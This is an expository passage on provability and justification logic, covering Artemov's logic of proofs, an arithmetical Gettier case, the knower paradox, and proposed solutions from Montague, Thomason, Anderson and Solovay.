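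A sound machine's predicate Prov(x) applies to exactly the sentences that are provable and true, but the machine cannot prove that Prov is factive. The paradox needs factivity as well as self-reference, so applying the diagonal lemma to Prov(x) causes no contradiction. The lemma yields a sentence D with D ↔ □¬D, and by the fixed-point theorem for GL, D is equivalent to □⊥, which is false.

The fixed-point theorem does not provide the missing sentence either, because D ↔ K¬D expands to D ↔ (□¬D ∧ ¬D), where the last D is outside the box, as in the liar condition. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this equivalence for any arithmetical sentence D.

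Tarski's theorem allows *partial truth predicates*. Logicians rank arithmetical sentences by how often their quantifiers switch between "for every number" and "for some number". For each rank n there is an arithmetical formula Trueₙ(x) for which PA proves Trueₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ whenever φ has rank n or lower. So Prov(x) ∧ Trueₙ(x) is a predicate of code numbers that expresses knowledge of sentences up to rank n, though no n covers every sentence. The diagonal lemma applies to this predicate, but the resulting sentence has a rank higher than n. PA does not necessarily prove the equivalence for sentences of that rank, so the contradiction does not follow.

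### An arithmetical Gettier case

"Provable" and "provable and true" pick out different sentences when a machine is unsound. The following example, modelled on Gettier's story about the Ford, shows that the definition of knowledge can then be too broad.

Let Con(PA) be the statement that PA is consistent, and let M be the machine that adds the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA. The example also uses Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The second term is found by replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the third by replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The theorem is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it.

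M reasons as follows:

1. ¬Con(PA), which is an axiom.
2. Therefore ¬Con(PA) or Goodstein's theorem.

Line 2 is provable in M, and it is true because Goodstein's theorem is true, so M knows it by the definition. But M derived it from a false axiom, and Goodstein's theorem played no part in the proof. M is in a worse position than Smith, who had no opinion about where Brown was. PA can prove that Goodstein's theorem implies Con(PA), so M proves that Goodstein's theorem is false.

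Every proof of line 2 in M must use the false axiom. If PA alone could prove line 2, then PA with the true axiom Con(PA) would prove Goodstein's theorem, but even this stronger theory is too weak to prove it.

The truth condition excludes some of M's errors. M proves ¬Con(PA) but does not know it, because it is false. M cannot draw this distinction itself, because it proves its own inconsistency, □⊥. Since it does not prove ⊥, it has *height* 1 in the terminology of Saitou and Noguchi. M proves □φ for every sentence φ, so it also proves φ ↔ (□φ ∧ φ), which is φ ↔ Kφ, and concludes that it knows every truth. The completeness theorem for S4Grz does not apply to such a machine.

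One could rule out the example by restricting the definition to machines whose axioms are all true. But this assumes soundness to exclude a case that a better account of justification should have excluded.

### Marchal's first-person knower

Marchal treats □ and K as two points of view on one machine. He writes B for □ and calls Bp the machine's belief that p. This belief is *third-person* because the machine can reason about it only through a numerical description of itself, as a patient might discuss a scan of his body with a surgeon. The *first-person* knower knows p when the machine believes p and p is true. Marchal says that adding truth gives the believer an "unbreakable umbilical cord with truth", so the knower, unlike the believer, cannot be wrong.

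Because GL and GLS give the same logic for K, Marchal concludes that the knower does not separate what it can prove from what is true. Under Grzegorczyk's axiom, two different worlds cannot access each other. Marchal takes this to describe a subjective time that cannot run backwards, which he compares with L. E. J. Brouwer's theory of consciousness. Because no arithmetical predicate expresses K, he also concludes that the knower cannot name itself or believe that it is any particular machine. He suggests that this might explain why some people would hesitate to accept an artificial brain. In his 2016 paper, he proposes this knower as a candidate for the machine's soul, which he says already knows that it is not a machine.

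These claims go well beyond the theorems. Tarski's argument shows that the machine has no predicate that it can *prove* equivalent to K in every case. This does not mean that the knower lacks a description, since for a sound machine Prov(x) applies to exactly the sentences it knows, although the machine cannot prove this. The order of worlds in a Kripke model also need not represent time. The proof of the completeness theorem does not involve experience, and the mathematics would be the same if K were called "strong provability", as Nogina calls it.

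A more basic objection is that the definition adds truth from outside the machine. A machine that proves φ can also prove □φ, and hence Kφ, and if it proves Kφ, it proves φ. So it proves that it knows exactly the sentences it proves, and M proves that it knows PA is inconsistent just as it proves that it knows 1 + 1 = 2. We can tell the two cases apart by comparing M's theorems with the natural numbers, but the truth condition does not help M to do so. Marchal explicitly assumes that arithmetical sentences are true or false independently of anyone, and he studies only machines that are correct about themselves. An externalist about knowledge might accept a truth condition that the machine cannot check, since on that view people can also know something without being able to tell that they meet the conditions for knowing it. But such a condition is awkward in a theory of the machine's own point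 of view, because it is what distinguishes the machine's knowledge from its beliefs.

The definition also reduces justification to the existence of a proof, since □φ states only that some proof of φ exists. A machine with one proof from true axioms and another from a false axiom satisfies the same □φ as a machine with only the bad proof, and the operator K does not record which proof the machine relied on. Gettier's problem does not depend on causality, since the trouble in M's proof comes entirely from a false premise. Marchal, however, told Meeker that he could not use Gettier's work because he starts without any notion of causality. His definition of knowledge does not exclude such cases; he avoids them by choosing sound machines.

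## Knowledge with explicit proofs

Defining knowledge as □φ ∧ φ leaves out which proof of φ the machine has. Replacing □φ, "there is a proof of φ", with t:φ, "t is a proof of φ", specifies the proof using a *term* t, an expression that names a particular proof. Gödel suggested this format in a 1938 lecture in Vienna as a way to interpret S4. He did not give a full set of principles, and the lecture remained unpublished until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had independently found a complete system, the *logic of proofs*, or LP.

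### Why factivity returns

Let Proof(x, y) be the arithmetical formula "x encodes a proof in PA of formula number y", so that □φ is ∃x Proof(x, ⌜φ⌝). For any particular number n and sentence φ, PA proves

Proof(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, calls this *explicit reflection*. There are two cases:

- If n encodes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and so it proves the conditional.
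- If n does not encode a proof of φ, then PA can establish this by checking n. It therefore refutes the "if" part, which also proves the conditional.

Neither case assumes that PA is sound. By Löb's theorem, however, PA can prove the existential version, □φ → φ, only when it can prove φ. That version is equivalent to "for every x, if x encodes a proof of φ, then φ". PA proves this for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but a single proof cannot contain infinitely many checks. For example, if φ is 0 = S0, PA can prove for each number that it does not encode a proof of φ, but it cannot prove that no number does. The obstacle is the extra numbers from the two-world model for GL. Explicit reflection avoids them because n is always an ordinary number.

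Explicit reflection does not show that the machine's axioms are true. The machine M from the arithmetical Gettier case adds the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA, so it has a one-line proof of ¬Con(PA). If n encodes that proof, M proves "if n encodes a proof in M of ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)" because it proves the second half. This conditional is false, since n does encode such a proof and ¬Con(PA) is false.

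### The logic of proofs

The terms of LP contain variables x, y, z for unspecified proofs and constants a, b, c for proofs of axioms. Three operations build longer terms from these. Besides the tautologies, the axioms are:

- *Application:* s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). If s proves an implication and t proves its first half, then s·t proves its second half.
- *Factivity:* t:φ → φ.
- *Proof checking:* t:φ → !t:(t:φ). If t proves φ, then !t proves that it does.
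- *Sum:* s:φ → (s + t):φ, and t:φ → (s + t):φ. The combined proof s + t proves whatever either of its parts proves.

The rules are modus ponens and a rule that lets one write c:φ for any axiom φ and constant c. A *constant specification* is a list of such assignments.

The sum s + t can be the proof s followed by the proof t, because a formal proof is a list of lines and counts as a proof of every line in it. If each proof had only one conclusion, a proof of ⊤ could not also prove ⊤ ∧ ⊤, so the principle x:⊤ → ¬x:(⊤ ∧ ⊤) would hold. Replacing its terms with boxes gives □⊤ → ¬□(⊤ ∧ ⊤), which contradicts S4, since S4 proves both □⊤ and □(⊤ ∧ ⊤).

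Necessitation becomes a theorem called *internalisation*: if LP proves φ, then it also proves p:φ for some term p. One builds p by following the proof of φ line by line, using a constant for each axiom, a proof check for each line of the form c:φ, and an application for each modus ponens.

Artemov illustrates the operations with a theorem of S4:

(□φ ∨ □ψ) → □(□φ ∨ ψ).

To find an explicit version, let x stand for a proof of φ and y for a proof of ψ. Let a and b be constants for two logical axioms:

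a:(x:φ → (x:φ ∨ ψ)) and b:(ψ → (x:φ ∨ ψ)).

The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Suppose x:φ. Proof checking gives !x:(x:φ), and application with a gives (a·!x):(x:φ ∨ ψ).
2. Suppose instead y:ψ. Application with b gives (b·y):(x:φ ∨ ψ).
3. By sum, a·!x + b·y proves x:φ ∨ ψ in both cases.

So LP proves

(x:φ ∨ y:ψ) → (a·!x + b·y):(x:φ ∨ ψ).

Without sum, we would need to know which of φ and ψ had been proved before we could name the proof of the conclusion.

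### How this answers Gödel's question

The *realisation theorem* generalises the example:

S4 proves A if and only if one can replace every □ in A with a term so that the result is a theorem of LP.

One direction is easy, because erasing the terms from LP's axioms leaves theorems of S4. For the other direction, Artemov gave an algorithm that builds the terms by working through a derivation of A. The derivation must be *cut-free*, meaning it uses only parts of A. The algorithm puts variables where the existence of a proof is a hypothesis in A, and terms built from those variables where it is a conclusion. His original algorithm could take exponentially many steps. Vladimir Brezhnev and Roman Kuznets later found one whose running time is polynomial in the length of the derivation.

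The *arithmetical completeness theorem* connects LP to PA. An interpretation replaces letters with arithmetical sentences, variables and constants with code numbers, and t:φ with the corresponding instance of Proof. It may use any decidable proof predicate that lists exactly the theorems of PA, provided that computable functions carry out the three operations. As Nogina states the theorem, for any finite constant specification,

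LP proves A if and only if PA proves A under every interpretation that makes the specification true.

The restriction to finite specifications is minor, since any single derivation uses only finitely many constants. The theorem also holds with "A is true" in place of "PA proves A". LP therefore covers both cases, whereas formal provability needed GL for the provable principles and GLS for the true ones.

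Gödel's 1933 note left open what notion of proof S4 describes. Artemov (2001), in *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics*, answers that S4 is LP with the proof terms erased. The sentence □(□⊥ → ⊥), which ruled out reading □ as formal provability, then no longer causes a problem. Its explicit version is c:(x:⊥ → ⊥), which means that c proves that the particular proof x does not prove a contradiction. For any given x, there is such a proof c in PA.

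In Solovay's result for GL, every □ stands for the same arithmetical formula, Prov. In the realisation theorem, two boxes in the same sentence can stand for different terms, so the theorem does not provide a single arithmetical predicate that replaces every □ and obeys S4.

Gödel, though, wanted to explain intuitionistic logic using ordinary mathematical proofs, and explicit terms help with this. Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov had informally described a proof of "A or B" as a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof of "if A, then B" as a method for turning proofs of A into proofs of B. Terms are objects that such methods can be applied to. S4Grz also links intuitionistic logic to arithmetic, but Artemov considers that link less significant, because "provable and true" relies on a classical notion of truth, which does not require a construction.

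### What explicit terms cannot express

S5 has no such reading in arithmetic. An explicit form of negative introspection would be ¬x:φ → t:(¬x:φ), with one term t for every sentence φ. But any proof x fails to prove infinitely many sentences. As Nogina points out, t would have to be a single finite proof of infinitely many theorems. A mixed principle does hold:

¬t:φ → □¬t:φ.

If t is not a proof of φ, PA can prove this by checking t. The machine can therefore recognise every failed proof, even though it can never prove that a sentence has no proof.

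Löb's axiom also cannot be made fully explicit. For φ = ⊥, its explicit version would have the form x:(s:⊥ → ⊥) → t:⊥. Since s:⊥ → ⊥ is an instance of factivity, some constant justifies it. Substituting that constant for x would give t:⊥, and factivity would then give ⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) reports Goris's result that the principles of GL with explicit versions in LP are exactly those that S4 also proves. In a logic with both □ and explicit terms, one can keep the inner □ of Löb's axiom and replace the other two with terms. The resulting formula, x:(□φ → φ) → l(x):φ, means that from a proof x of □φ → φ one can compute a proof l(x) of φ.

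Shamkanov (2016) proves a realisation theorem for GL in *A realization theorem for the Gödel-Löb provability logic*. A logic of terms that matches GL exactly cannot include the factivity principle t:φ → φ, because replacing "t:" with "□" gives □φ → φ, which GL does not prove.

### Terms that justify sentences about themselves

LP's rule for constants allows c:φ even when φ mentions c. Kuznets (2009), in *Self-Referential Justifications in Epistemic Logic*, asked whether the realisation theorem needs such constants. For S4 it does, and his example is the theorem

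¬□¬(P → □P).

The part ¬(P → □P) is equivalent to "P is true, but I do not know P". By the theorem, nobody can know this about themselves. Someone who did would know P and would also know that they did not know P. By factivity, they would then not know P, which is a contradiction.

To make this explicit, let x be the supposed justification and let s be the term c·x. Choose c so that

c:(¬(P → s:P) → P).

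The sentence in brackets is a tautology, since an implication is false only when its first half is true. For simplicity, suppose it is an axiom of the system. Now assume x:¬(P → s:P). Application gives (c·x):P, which is s:P. But factivity gives ¬(P → s:P), so s:P is false. This contradiction proves the explicit version, ¬x:¬(P → s:P). Since s contains c, c justifies a sentence about itself.

Other realisations of the theorem exist, but Kuznets proved that none of them avoids self-reference of this kind. He allowed every assignment c:φ in which φ does not mention c, and then showed that for any choice of terms there is a model with one world in which the resulting sentence is false. His results for other logics, all of which include distribution and necessitation, are as follows:

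| Logic | Further axioms | Terms about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| K | None | Avoidable |
| D | ¬□⊥ | Avoidable |
| T | Factivity | Required |
| K4 | Positive introspection | Required |
| D4 | ¬□⊥, positive introspection | Required |
| S4 | Factivity, positive introspection | Required |
| K5, K45, KD45, S5 | Negative introspection, alone or with others | Left open |

T and K4 share no axioms beyond those of K, so neither factivity nor positive introspection is solely responsible for self-reference. For K and D, Kuznets assigned a level to every constant and variable and built the realisation so that each term has a higher level than the sentence it justifies. This also rules out longer circles, such as when one term justifies a sentence about a second term and the second justifies a sentence about the first.

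Self-reference of this kind produces no paradox. An argument for "if F, then F" works for every sentence F, including sentences about that argument. But this self-reference restricts how we can interpret LP in arithmetic. Under the standard numbering, the code of a proof is larger than any number mentioned in the sentence it proves, so no proof can prove a sentence that contains that proof's code. An interpretation of c must number proofs differently, so that a small number can stand for a long proof. The completeness theorem permits this because it does not require the standard proof predicate.

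### From proofs to reasons

Most knowledge does not come from formal proof. You probably know that Abraham Lincoln was tall from books and photographs, for example. *Justification logic* uses the same notation, t:φ, to mean "t is a reason for φ". Its basic system has application and sum but not factivity, since people can have good reasons for false beliefs. Adding factivity and proof checking gives LP again.

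The constant specification now describes which axioms an agent accepts as justified. An agent with an empty specification is a complete sceptic. It has no unconditional reason for anything, but it can still work out that if x is a reason for φ, then some other term is a reason for ψ.

The usual models combine Hintikka's possible worlds with a list of which reasons are relevant to which sentences. In such a model, t:φ is true at a world when φ is true at every accessible world and t is admissible evidence for φ. "Admissible" means roughly what it does in a court of law, where the jury should consider admissible evidence but may not find it conclusive. The second condition resembles Fagin and Halpern's awareness requirement, except that the operations on terms determine how evidence for some sentences yields evidence for others.

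This lets the notation express distinctions that □ cannot. Fermat's last theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable, so □ applies to both, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not usually a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

### The red barn

In the barn case, Henry looks at the only real barn in a county full of façades and believes, correctly but by luck, that it is a barn. In Kripke's variant, the real barn is red and none of the façades are. Henry believes that there is a red barn in front of him. He seems to know this, because he would not believe it if it were false. Yet he still seems not to know that there is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. If both judgments are right, he knows that the object is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn, a combination that the philosopher Fred Dretske called an embarrassment.

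Let B be "there is a barn in front of me" and R be "the barn is red". With a single operator □, the case involves □(B ∧ R), □((B ∧ R) → B) and □B. The first two count as knowledge and the third does not, although it follows from them by distribution.

With explicit reasons, the assumptions are:

1. u:B, where u is the barn-like appearance of the object.
2. v:(B ∧ R), where v is its appearance as a red barn.
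3. a:((B ∧ R) → B), where a is a reason for a logical truth.

Applying a to v gives (a·v):B, so Henry has two reasons for the same belief. The belief based on u is true only by luck, because the façades look the same, but the belief based on a·v is knowledge that follows from other things he knows. Deduction still extends knowledge, and u's failure to give knowledge is not a counterexample.

But the labels "lucky" and "knowledge" come from the story, not from the logic, which proves (a·v):B and u:B in the same sense of "reason". To conclude that a·v gives knowledge, we must also assume that applying one knowledge-giving reason to another produces a third. Someone who thinks that deduction can fail to extend knowledge will reject this assumption. The example gives it some independent support. If the object were a façade, it would not be red, so Henry would not have v and would not believe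 B for the reason a·v. His belief is therefore sensitive in Nozick's sense, provided that we ask what he would believe for that reason.

Explicit terms also show where machine M went wrong. Let d be M's constant for the false axiom ¬Con(PA), and let b be a constant for the step from ¬Con(PA) to "¬Con(PA) or Goodstein's theorem". M's term for this true disjunction is b·d, which contains the constant for the false axiom. A machine that had proved Goodstein's theorem from true axioms would have a different term for the same disjunction.

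### Good evidence and ideal agents

The notation does not mark d as a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that justification logic does not analyse what it means for t to justify φ, just as propositional logic treats "p or q" without examining p or q. Adding factivity excludes reasons for false sentences, but not Gettier cases.

Sum also fits proofs better than it fits ordinary evidence. A proof remains a proof when we add lines to it. But suppose Henry sees the barn and then reads a reliable report about the façades. His combined evidence no longer seems to justify his belief that there is a barn. The sum axiom, however, implies that u + t is a reason for B whatever t is. Some justification logics omit sum, though the standard realisation of S4 needs it.

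Artemov argues that explicit reasons ease the problem of logical omniscience, because one cannot assert t:φ without producing t. A student who knows the axioms of PA has no term for the infinitude of primes until she has constructed one, and the terms for some theorems may be too long to write down. But if every axiom has a constant, the sentences for which *some* term exists are still closed under deduction, so an agent who counts as knowing all of them is as idealised as the agent of S4.

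## The knower paradox: knowledge as a predicate of sentences

The logic of "provable and true" and the logic of proofs both link S4 to arithmetic, but neither supplies a predicate K(x) of code numbers that obeys the axioms of S4. In a theory with basic arithmetic, any such predicate leads to a contradiction, the *knower paradox*. Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, found it while working on the surprise examination puzzle. In the puzzle, a teacher announces an exam for next week, on a day that the pupils will not know in advance. The pupils rule out the last day, since they would know by the evening before, and then each earlier day in turn until none is left. Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1988) say that the 1960 paper reconstructs this puzzle as a variant of the liar paradox.

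The paradox centres on the statement "We know that this statement is false." If it is true, then we know that it is false, so it is false. It therefore cannot be true. But this proves that it is false, so we know that it is false, which makes it true.

### The derivation

Let K(x) mean "the machine knows sentence number x", and write K(φ) for K(⌜φ⌝). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D for which the theory proves D ↔ K(¬D). The derivation needs three assumptions:

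- *Factivity:* K(¬D) → ¬D. Call this conditional F.
- *Knowledge of factivity:* K(F).
- *Closure:* if ¬D is derivable from F and the machine knows F, then the machine knows ¬D.

The contradiction then follows:

1. D ↔ K(¬D), by the diagonal lemma.
2. D → K(¬D), from line 1.
3. K(¬D) → ¬D, by factivity.
4. D → ¬D, from lines 2 and 3, and therefore ¬D.
5. ¬D is derivable from F, because lines 1 to 4 derive it.
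6. K(F), by knowledge of factivity.
7. K(¬D), from lines 5 and 6 by closure.
8. D, from lines 1 and 7, which contradicts line 4.

We use factivity in line 3, and the machine uses it in lines 6 and 7 to repeat our reasoning. A machine that did not know that its knowledge was factive could not derive ¬D as we did, and D would simply be false.

### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Montague published a simpler result. Suppose that a theory contains Robinson arithmetic, Q, and has a predicate K with two properties:

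- The theory proves K(φ) → φ for every sentence φ.
- Whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves K(φ).

Then the theory is inconsistent. It proves ¬D as in lines 1 to 4, necessitation gives K(¬D), and line 1 gives D. The proof needs no separate closure assumption, because necessitation applies directly to the theorem ¬D.

*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes this theorem and the knower paradox as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. Tarski ruled out a predicate for which a theory proves True(φ) ↔ φ. Montague kept one half of this equivalence, K(φ) → φ, but replaced the other half with a rule that applies only to theorems. Far more notions satisfy Montague's conditions than Tarski's. Montague was concerned with necessity, and he concluded that treating it as a predicate would mean giving up almost all of modal logic.

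Formal provability avoids the paradox because PA has necessitation for Prov but not factivity, the schema Prov(φ) → φ. If we add this schema to PA for every φ, with Prov still meaning provability in PA, necessitation fails because the stronger theory proves that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove.

### Belief without factivity

One might expect belief to be safer than knowledge, since beliefs can be false. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that an ideal believer runs into similar trouble. Let B(φ) mean "the reasoner believes φ", and suppose that the reasoner believes the axioms of Q and has these properties:

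- *Closure:* she believes whatever follows from her beliefs.
- *Positive introspection:* if she believes φ, she believes B(φ).
- *Confidence:* for every φ, she believes B(φ) → φ.

Let D now be a sentence for which Q proves D ↔ B(¬D). The reasoner's beliefs develop as follows:

1. She believes D ↔ B(¬D), because it follows from Q.
2. She believes B(¬D) → ¬D, by confidence.
3. She believes ¬D, because it follows from lines 1 and 2.
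4. She believes B(¬D), by positive introspection.
5. She believes D, because it follows from lines 1 and 4.

By closure, she now believes every sentence. As *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) summarises the result, an ideal believer of this kind with consistent beliefs cannot believe that Q is true. The argument is the same as in the knower paradox, but here the contradiction is only among the reasoner's beliefs, so we can describe her without contradicting ourselves.

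Löb's theorem has the same consequence for a machine that proves □φ → φ for every φ. The theorem's proof requires the machine to prove that its theorems are closed under deduction, whereas the beliefs of Thomason's reasoner must be closed under deduction, but the reasoner need not believe that they are. But Löb's theorem also applies to a machine that proves □φ → φ for only a single φ.

If B is formal provability, D is equivalent to □⊥. In that case, ¬D and the confidence that line 2 requires, □¬D → ¬D, are both equivalent to the statement that the machine is consistent. Thomason's reasoner therefore makes the same mistake as Smullyan's visitor to the island, who believed that she was consistent.

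Charles Cross, who wrote the 2001 paper on belief, also claimed a similar result for non-ideal believers whose beliefs need not be closed under deduction. He later added a note to the abstract announcing an important correction, so the original claim is not safe to use.

### Which assumption is at fault?

Most responses to the knower paradox reject factivity, knowledge of factivity or closure. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, keeps all three and attributes the paradox to classical logic. Poggiolesi (2008), in *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, argues against knowledge of factivity. She keeps factivity itself because the definition of knowledge as justified true belief includes it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the counterpart of knowledge of factivity also fails for provability.

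She also points out that factivity and closure are conditionals that describe how knowledge behaves, while K(F) credits the machine with a particular piece of knowledge. C. Anthony Anderson had already used the last two arguments in 1983, and he admitted that they were not conclusive.

A variant in Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* makes the argument from form look weaker. It replaces K(F) with K(⊤), the claim that the machine knows some simple tautology, which almost nobody would deny. Let S be a sentence with S ↔ ¬K(S). If K(S), then factivity gives S and hence ¬K(S). So ¬K(S) holds, and therefore S. Since S is now a theorem, it is derivable from ⊤. The machine knows ⊤, so by closure it knows S, which contradicts ¬K(S).

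But this variant also needs a stronger form of closure. The derivation of S uses factivity, so closure must cover derivations in a system that has factivity among its axioms. In such a system K(φ) → φ is a theorem, and so derivable from ⊤. Closure then yields K(K(φ) → φ) from K(⊤), so the variant still implies that factivity is known.

### Does it help to drop closure?

Cross argued in 2001 that rejecting closure does not remove the paradox. Even if a person does not know everything that follows from what she knows, we can define a predicate for the sentences that do follow:

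K′(x): for some y, the machine knows sentence y, and sentence x is derivable from sentence y.

Now let D be a sentence with D ↔ K′(¬D), and let F′ be K′(¬D) → ¬D. Assume that F′ holds and follows from something the machine knows. As before, ¬D is derivable from F′. Since F′ is derivable from something the machine knows, so is ¬D, and hence K′(¬D), which gives D. The argument relies on joining two derivations end to end. It does not assume that the machine knows what it could derive.

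Gabriel Uzquiano challenged one of Cross's assumptions in 2004, and Cross replied the same year. Poggiolesi accepts Cross's result and concludes that closure cannot be the source of the paradox. This conclusion seems premature, because Cross's assumptions about K′ are not the original assumptions about K. F′ is plausible even to someone who rejects closure, since a consequence of a known truth is true whether or not anyone knows it. The assumption that F′ follows from the machine's knowledge is more doubtful, because it requires the machine to know enough to establish that *all* the consequences of its knowledge are reliable, at least about ¬D. Someone who rejects closure can also reject this assumption, but needs a separate reason to do so.

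The dispute makes little difference for the idealised machines in this field. Their lists contain every consequence of what is on them, so K and K′ apply to the same sentences.

### Three solutions from provability logic

Paul Égré compared three ways to avoid the paradox in *The knower paradox in the light of provability interpretations of modal logic* (2005). De Vos and colleagues then judged them by three requirements that Susan Haack set out in 1978 for solving a paradox:

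- The solution must provide a consistent formal theory that shows which assumption to drop.
- It must give a reason for dropping that assumption other than the paradox itself.
- It must have the right scope. It is too narrow if closely related paradoxes remain, and too broad if it destroys reasoning that we want to keep.

In 1978 Brian Skyrms avoided self-reference by building a series of languages. The lowest is the language of arithmetic, and each later language adds the sentence Prov('φ') for every φ in the language before it. The name 'φ' is not a number, so the diagonal lemma, which needs a formula with a number variable, cannot be applied to Prov. The resulting theory has factivity, distribution, positive introspection and necessitation, and it is consistent if Q is.

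The theory does not prove D ↔ Prov('¬D') for any sentence D, but it also does not prove G ↔ ¬Prov('G') for any sentence G, so it has no Gödel sentence for its own predicate. De Vos and colleagues therefore call the solution too broad. They also find no independent reason to exclude such sentences, since Skyrms's arguments concern modal notions in general and show at most that S4 is attractive.

The reasoning behind Montague's theorem shows, however, that any consistent theory with both factivity and necessitation must lack G. Factivity would give ¬Prov('G') and hence G, and necessitation would then give Prov('G'), a contradiction. So the complaint about scope applies to any consistent theory that keeps both principles.

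*Anderson's levels of knowledge.* Anderson imagined a man called James and a formal system made up of Q and everything James knows. Because all its theorems are true, the system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so James does not know that sentence. But anyone who follows this argument knows it. If James follows the argument, he seems to need two kinds of knowledge, one from before he reflected on the system and one from after.

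Anderson therefore uses a series of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. James knows at level 0 what Q proves. At level 1 he knows what follows from Q together with the factivity of K₀, and each later level adds the factivity of the one before. So Kᵢ₊₁(Kᵢ(φ) → φ) always holds, but Kᵢ(Kᵢ(φ) → φ) can fail. If D is equivalent to Kᵢ(¬D), James can work out ¬D, but he knows it only at level i + 1. D does not follow, because it would require him to know ¬D at level i.

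Poggiolesi objects that Anderson changes the meaning of "proof" halfway through. James's original knowledge comes from proofs in a formal system, while his knowledge of the Gödel sentence comes from informal reflection on whether that system is sound. She adds that English has only one verb "to know", modelling this objection on Kripke's complaint that Tarski's hierarchy needs many truth predicates where English has one.

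De Vos and colleagues reply that two ways of gaining knowledge are a good reason to have two levels. They compare the levels with the series PA, PA plus the consistency of PA, PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on. They find that Anderson's solution meets all of Haack's requirements, at least provisionally. Later they prefer Solovay's system because, they argue, two kinds of proof cannot justify infinitely many levels. This argument fits badly with their own comparison, in which every further consistency statement justifies a new level.

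A more serious difficulty is that Anderson's system has no predicate for "James knows this at some level". If we added one and gave it both factivity and necessitation, Montague's contradiction would return.

*Solovay: restricted necessitation.* Égré's remaining solution uses GLS, which has factivity as an axiom but does not allow necessitation on that axiom, so line 6 of the derivation, K(F), does not follow. GLS also keeps a Gödel sentence, ¬□⊥.

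De Vos and colleagues at first find that this solution lacks the required independent reason, because Égré restricts necessitation only to block the paradox. They then supply two such reasons: that the restriction is correct if knowledge is provability, and that GLS creates no new knowledge, since PA already proves every realisation of φ whenever GLS proves □φ.

| Solution | What it gives up | Independent reason | Scope |
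|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Sentences about their own provability | None found | Too broad |
| Anderson | A single knowledge predicate | Provisionally yes | Provisionally right |
| Solovay | Necessitation for factivity | Provisionally yes, with the added arguments | Provisionally right |

De Vos and colleagues give little evidence for their verdicts on scope. They count a solution as not too narrow if it is consistent, which the formal requirement already includes, and they test whether it is too broad mainly with one example, the Gödel sentence.

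The case for both Anderson's and Solovay's solutions also depends on treating knowledge as provability, and de Vos and colleagues give examples of each without the other. Mathematicians know that the Gödel sentence of PA is true, but PA cannot prove it. Catalan conjectured in 1844 that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive powers of positive whole numbers with exponents above 1. Nobody knew this was true before 2002, although it was presumably provable in PA all along.

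Poggiolesi also favours GLS, and describes its theorems as exactly what an idealised mathematician knows. This cannot be right if □ stands for that mathematician's knowledge. GLS proves ¬□⊥, so he would know that he is consistent, but it also proves ¬□¬□⊥, so he would know that he does not know this. GLS is better understood as a list of truths about a knower, some of which the knower cannot know.

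Égré linked the last two solutions by calling PA⁺ the counterpart of the lowest theory in Anderson's hierarchy. PA⁺ adds Prov(φ) → φ to PA for every φ. Poggiolesi took Égré to mean that the two theories are identical, and showed that they are not. For example, Anderson's theory has a stronger closure principle. She also argued that PA⁺ is incoherent, because an arithmetical proof predicate always obeys necessitation, but PA⁺ must not allow it. De Vos and colleagues replied that counterparts need not be identical, and that each theory extends its base by adding factivity for a predicate. They also answered the charge of incoherence by reading Prov as provability in PA, since only provability in PA⁺ itself would have to obey necessitation in PA⁺.

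### Keeping knowledge an operator

Montague responded by treating necessity as an operator, and Hilary Putnam agreed in 1967 that this avoids the paradox. Treating knowledge as an operator preserves factivity, knowledge of factivity, closure and necessitation together. Grim reports a proof by Evan Conyers that adding an operator K with the knower's axioms to Q introduces no contradiction. Conyers erases every K from a derivation. Factivity, Kφ → φ, and knowledge of factivity both become φ → φ, and closure also becomes a logical truth. If the axioms for K led to a contradiction, erasing K would leave a contradiction in Q.

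This shows only that the axioms are consistent, since it treats "the machine knows φ" as if it meant "φ". Erasing K doesn't work when K is a predicate, because K(x) applies to a number, and erasing K would leave a number where a sentence should be.

Another reason to prefer operators has nothing to do with paradox. In a 1947 discussion of truth, Casimir Lewy pointed out that the words in a sentence could have meant something else. If necessity is a predicate of sentences, "'2 + 2 = 4' is necessary" seems not to be necessary itself, because "4" could have meant 5. Laan replies that we can fix the meanings in advance, for example by reading the predicate as "necessary in English as it actually is".

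Operators cannot express general claims. Laan's example is "Every analytic truth is necessary", which a predicate expresses as ∀x(AT(x) → N(x)), where AT means "is an analytic truth" and N means "is necessary". Perlis wants a reasoner to be able to think "I have a false belief" without saying which one. He also wants it to understand general rules about language, such as "if the subject of a sentence is plural, make the verb plural".

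A logic with variables that range over sentences can express some of these claims. For example, "I have a false belief" becomes ∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p). Claims that depend on how sentences are built, such as "the machine knows every instance of the induction axiom", still need names or codes for sentences.

Grim shows that the paradox can arise for an operator if sentences themselves serve as codes. He extends Q with sentence variables, quantifiers over them and a sign for identity between sentences. He pairs every formula with a closed sentence that encodes it. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" might encode "there are infinitely many primes". Further axioms let the system derive the code of the sentence that results from applying a formula to its own code. The proof of the diagonal lemma then works with sentences in place of numbers.

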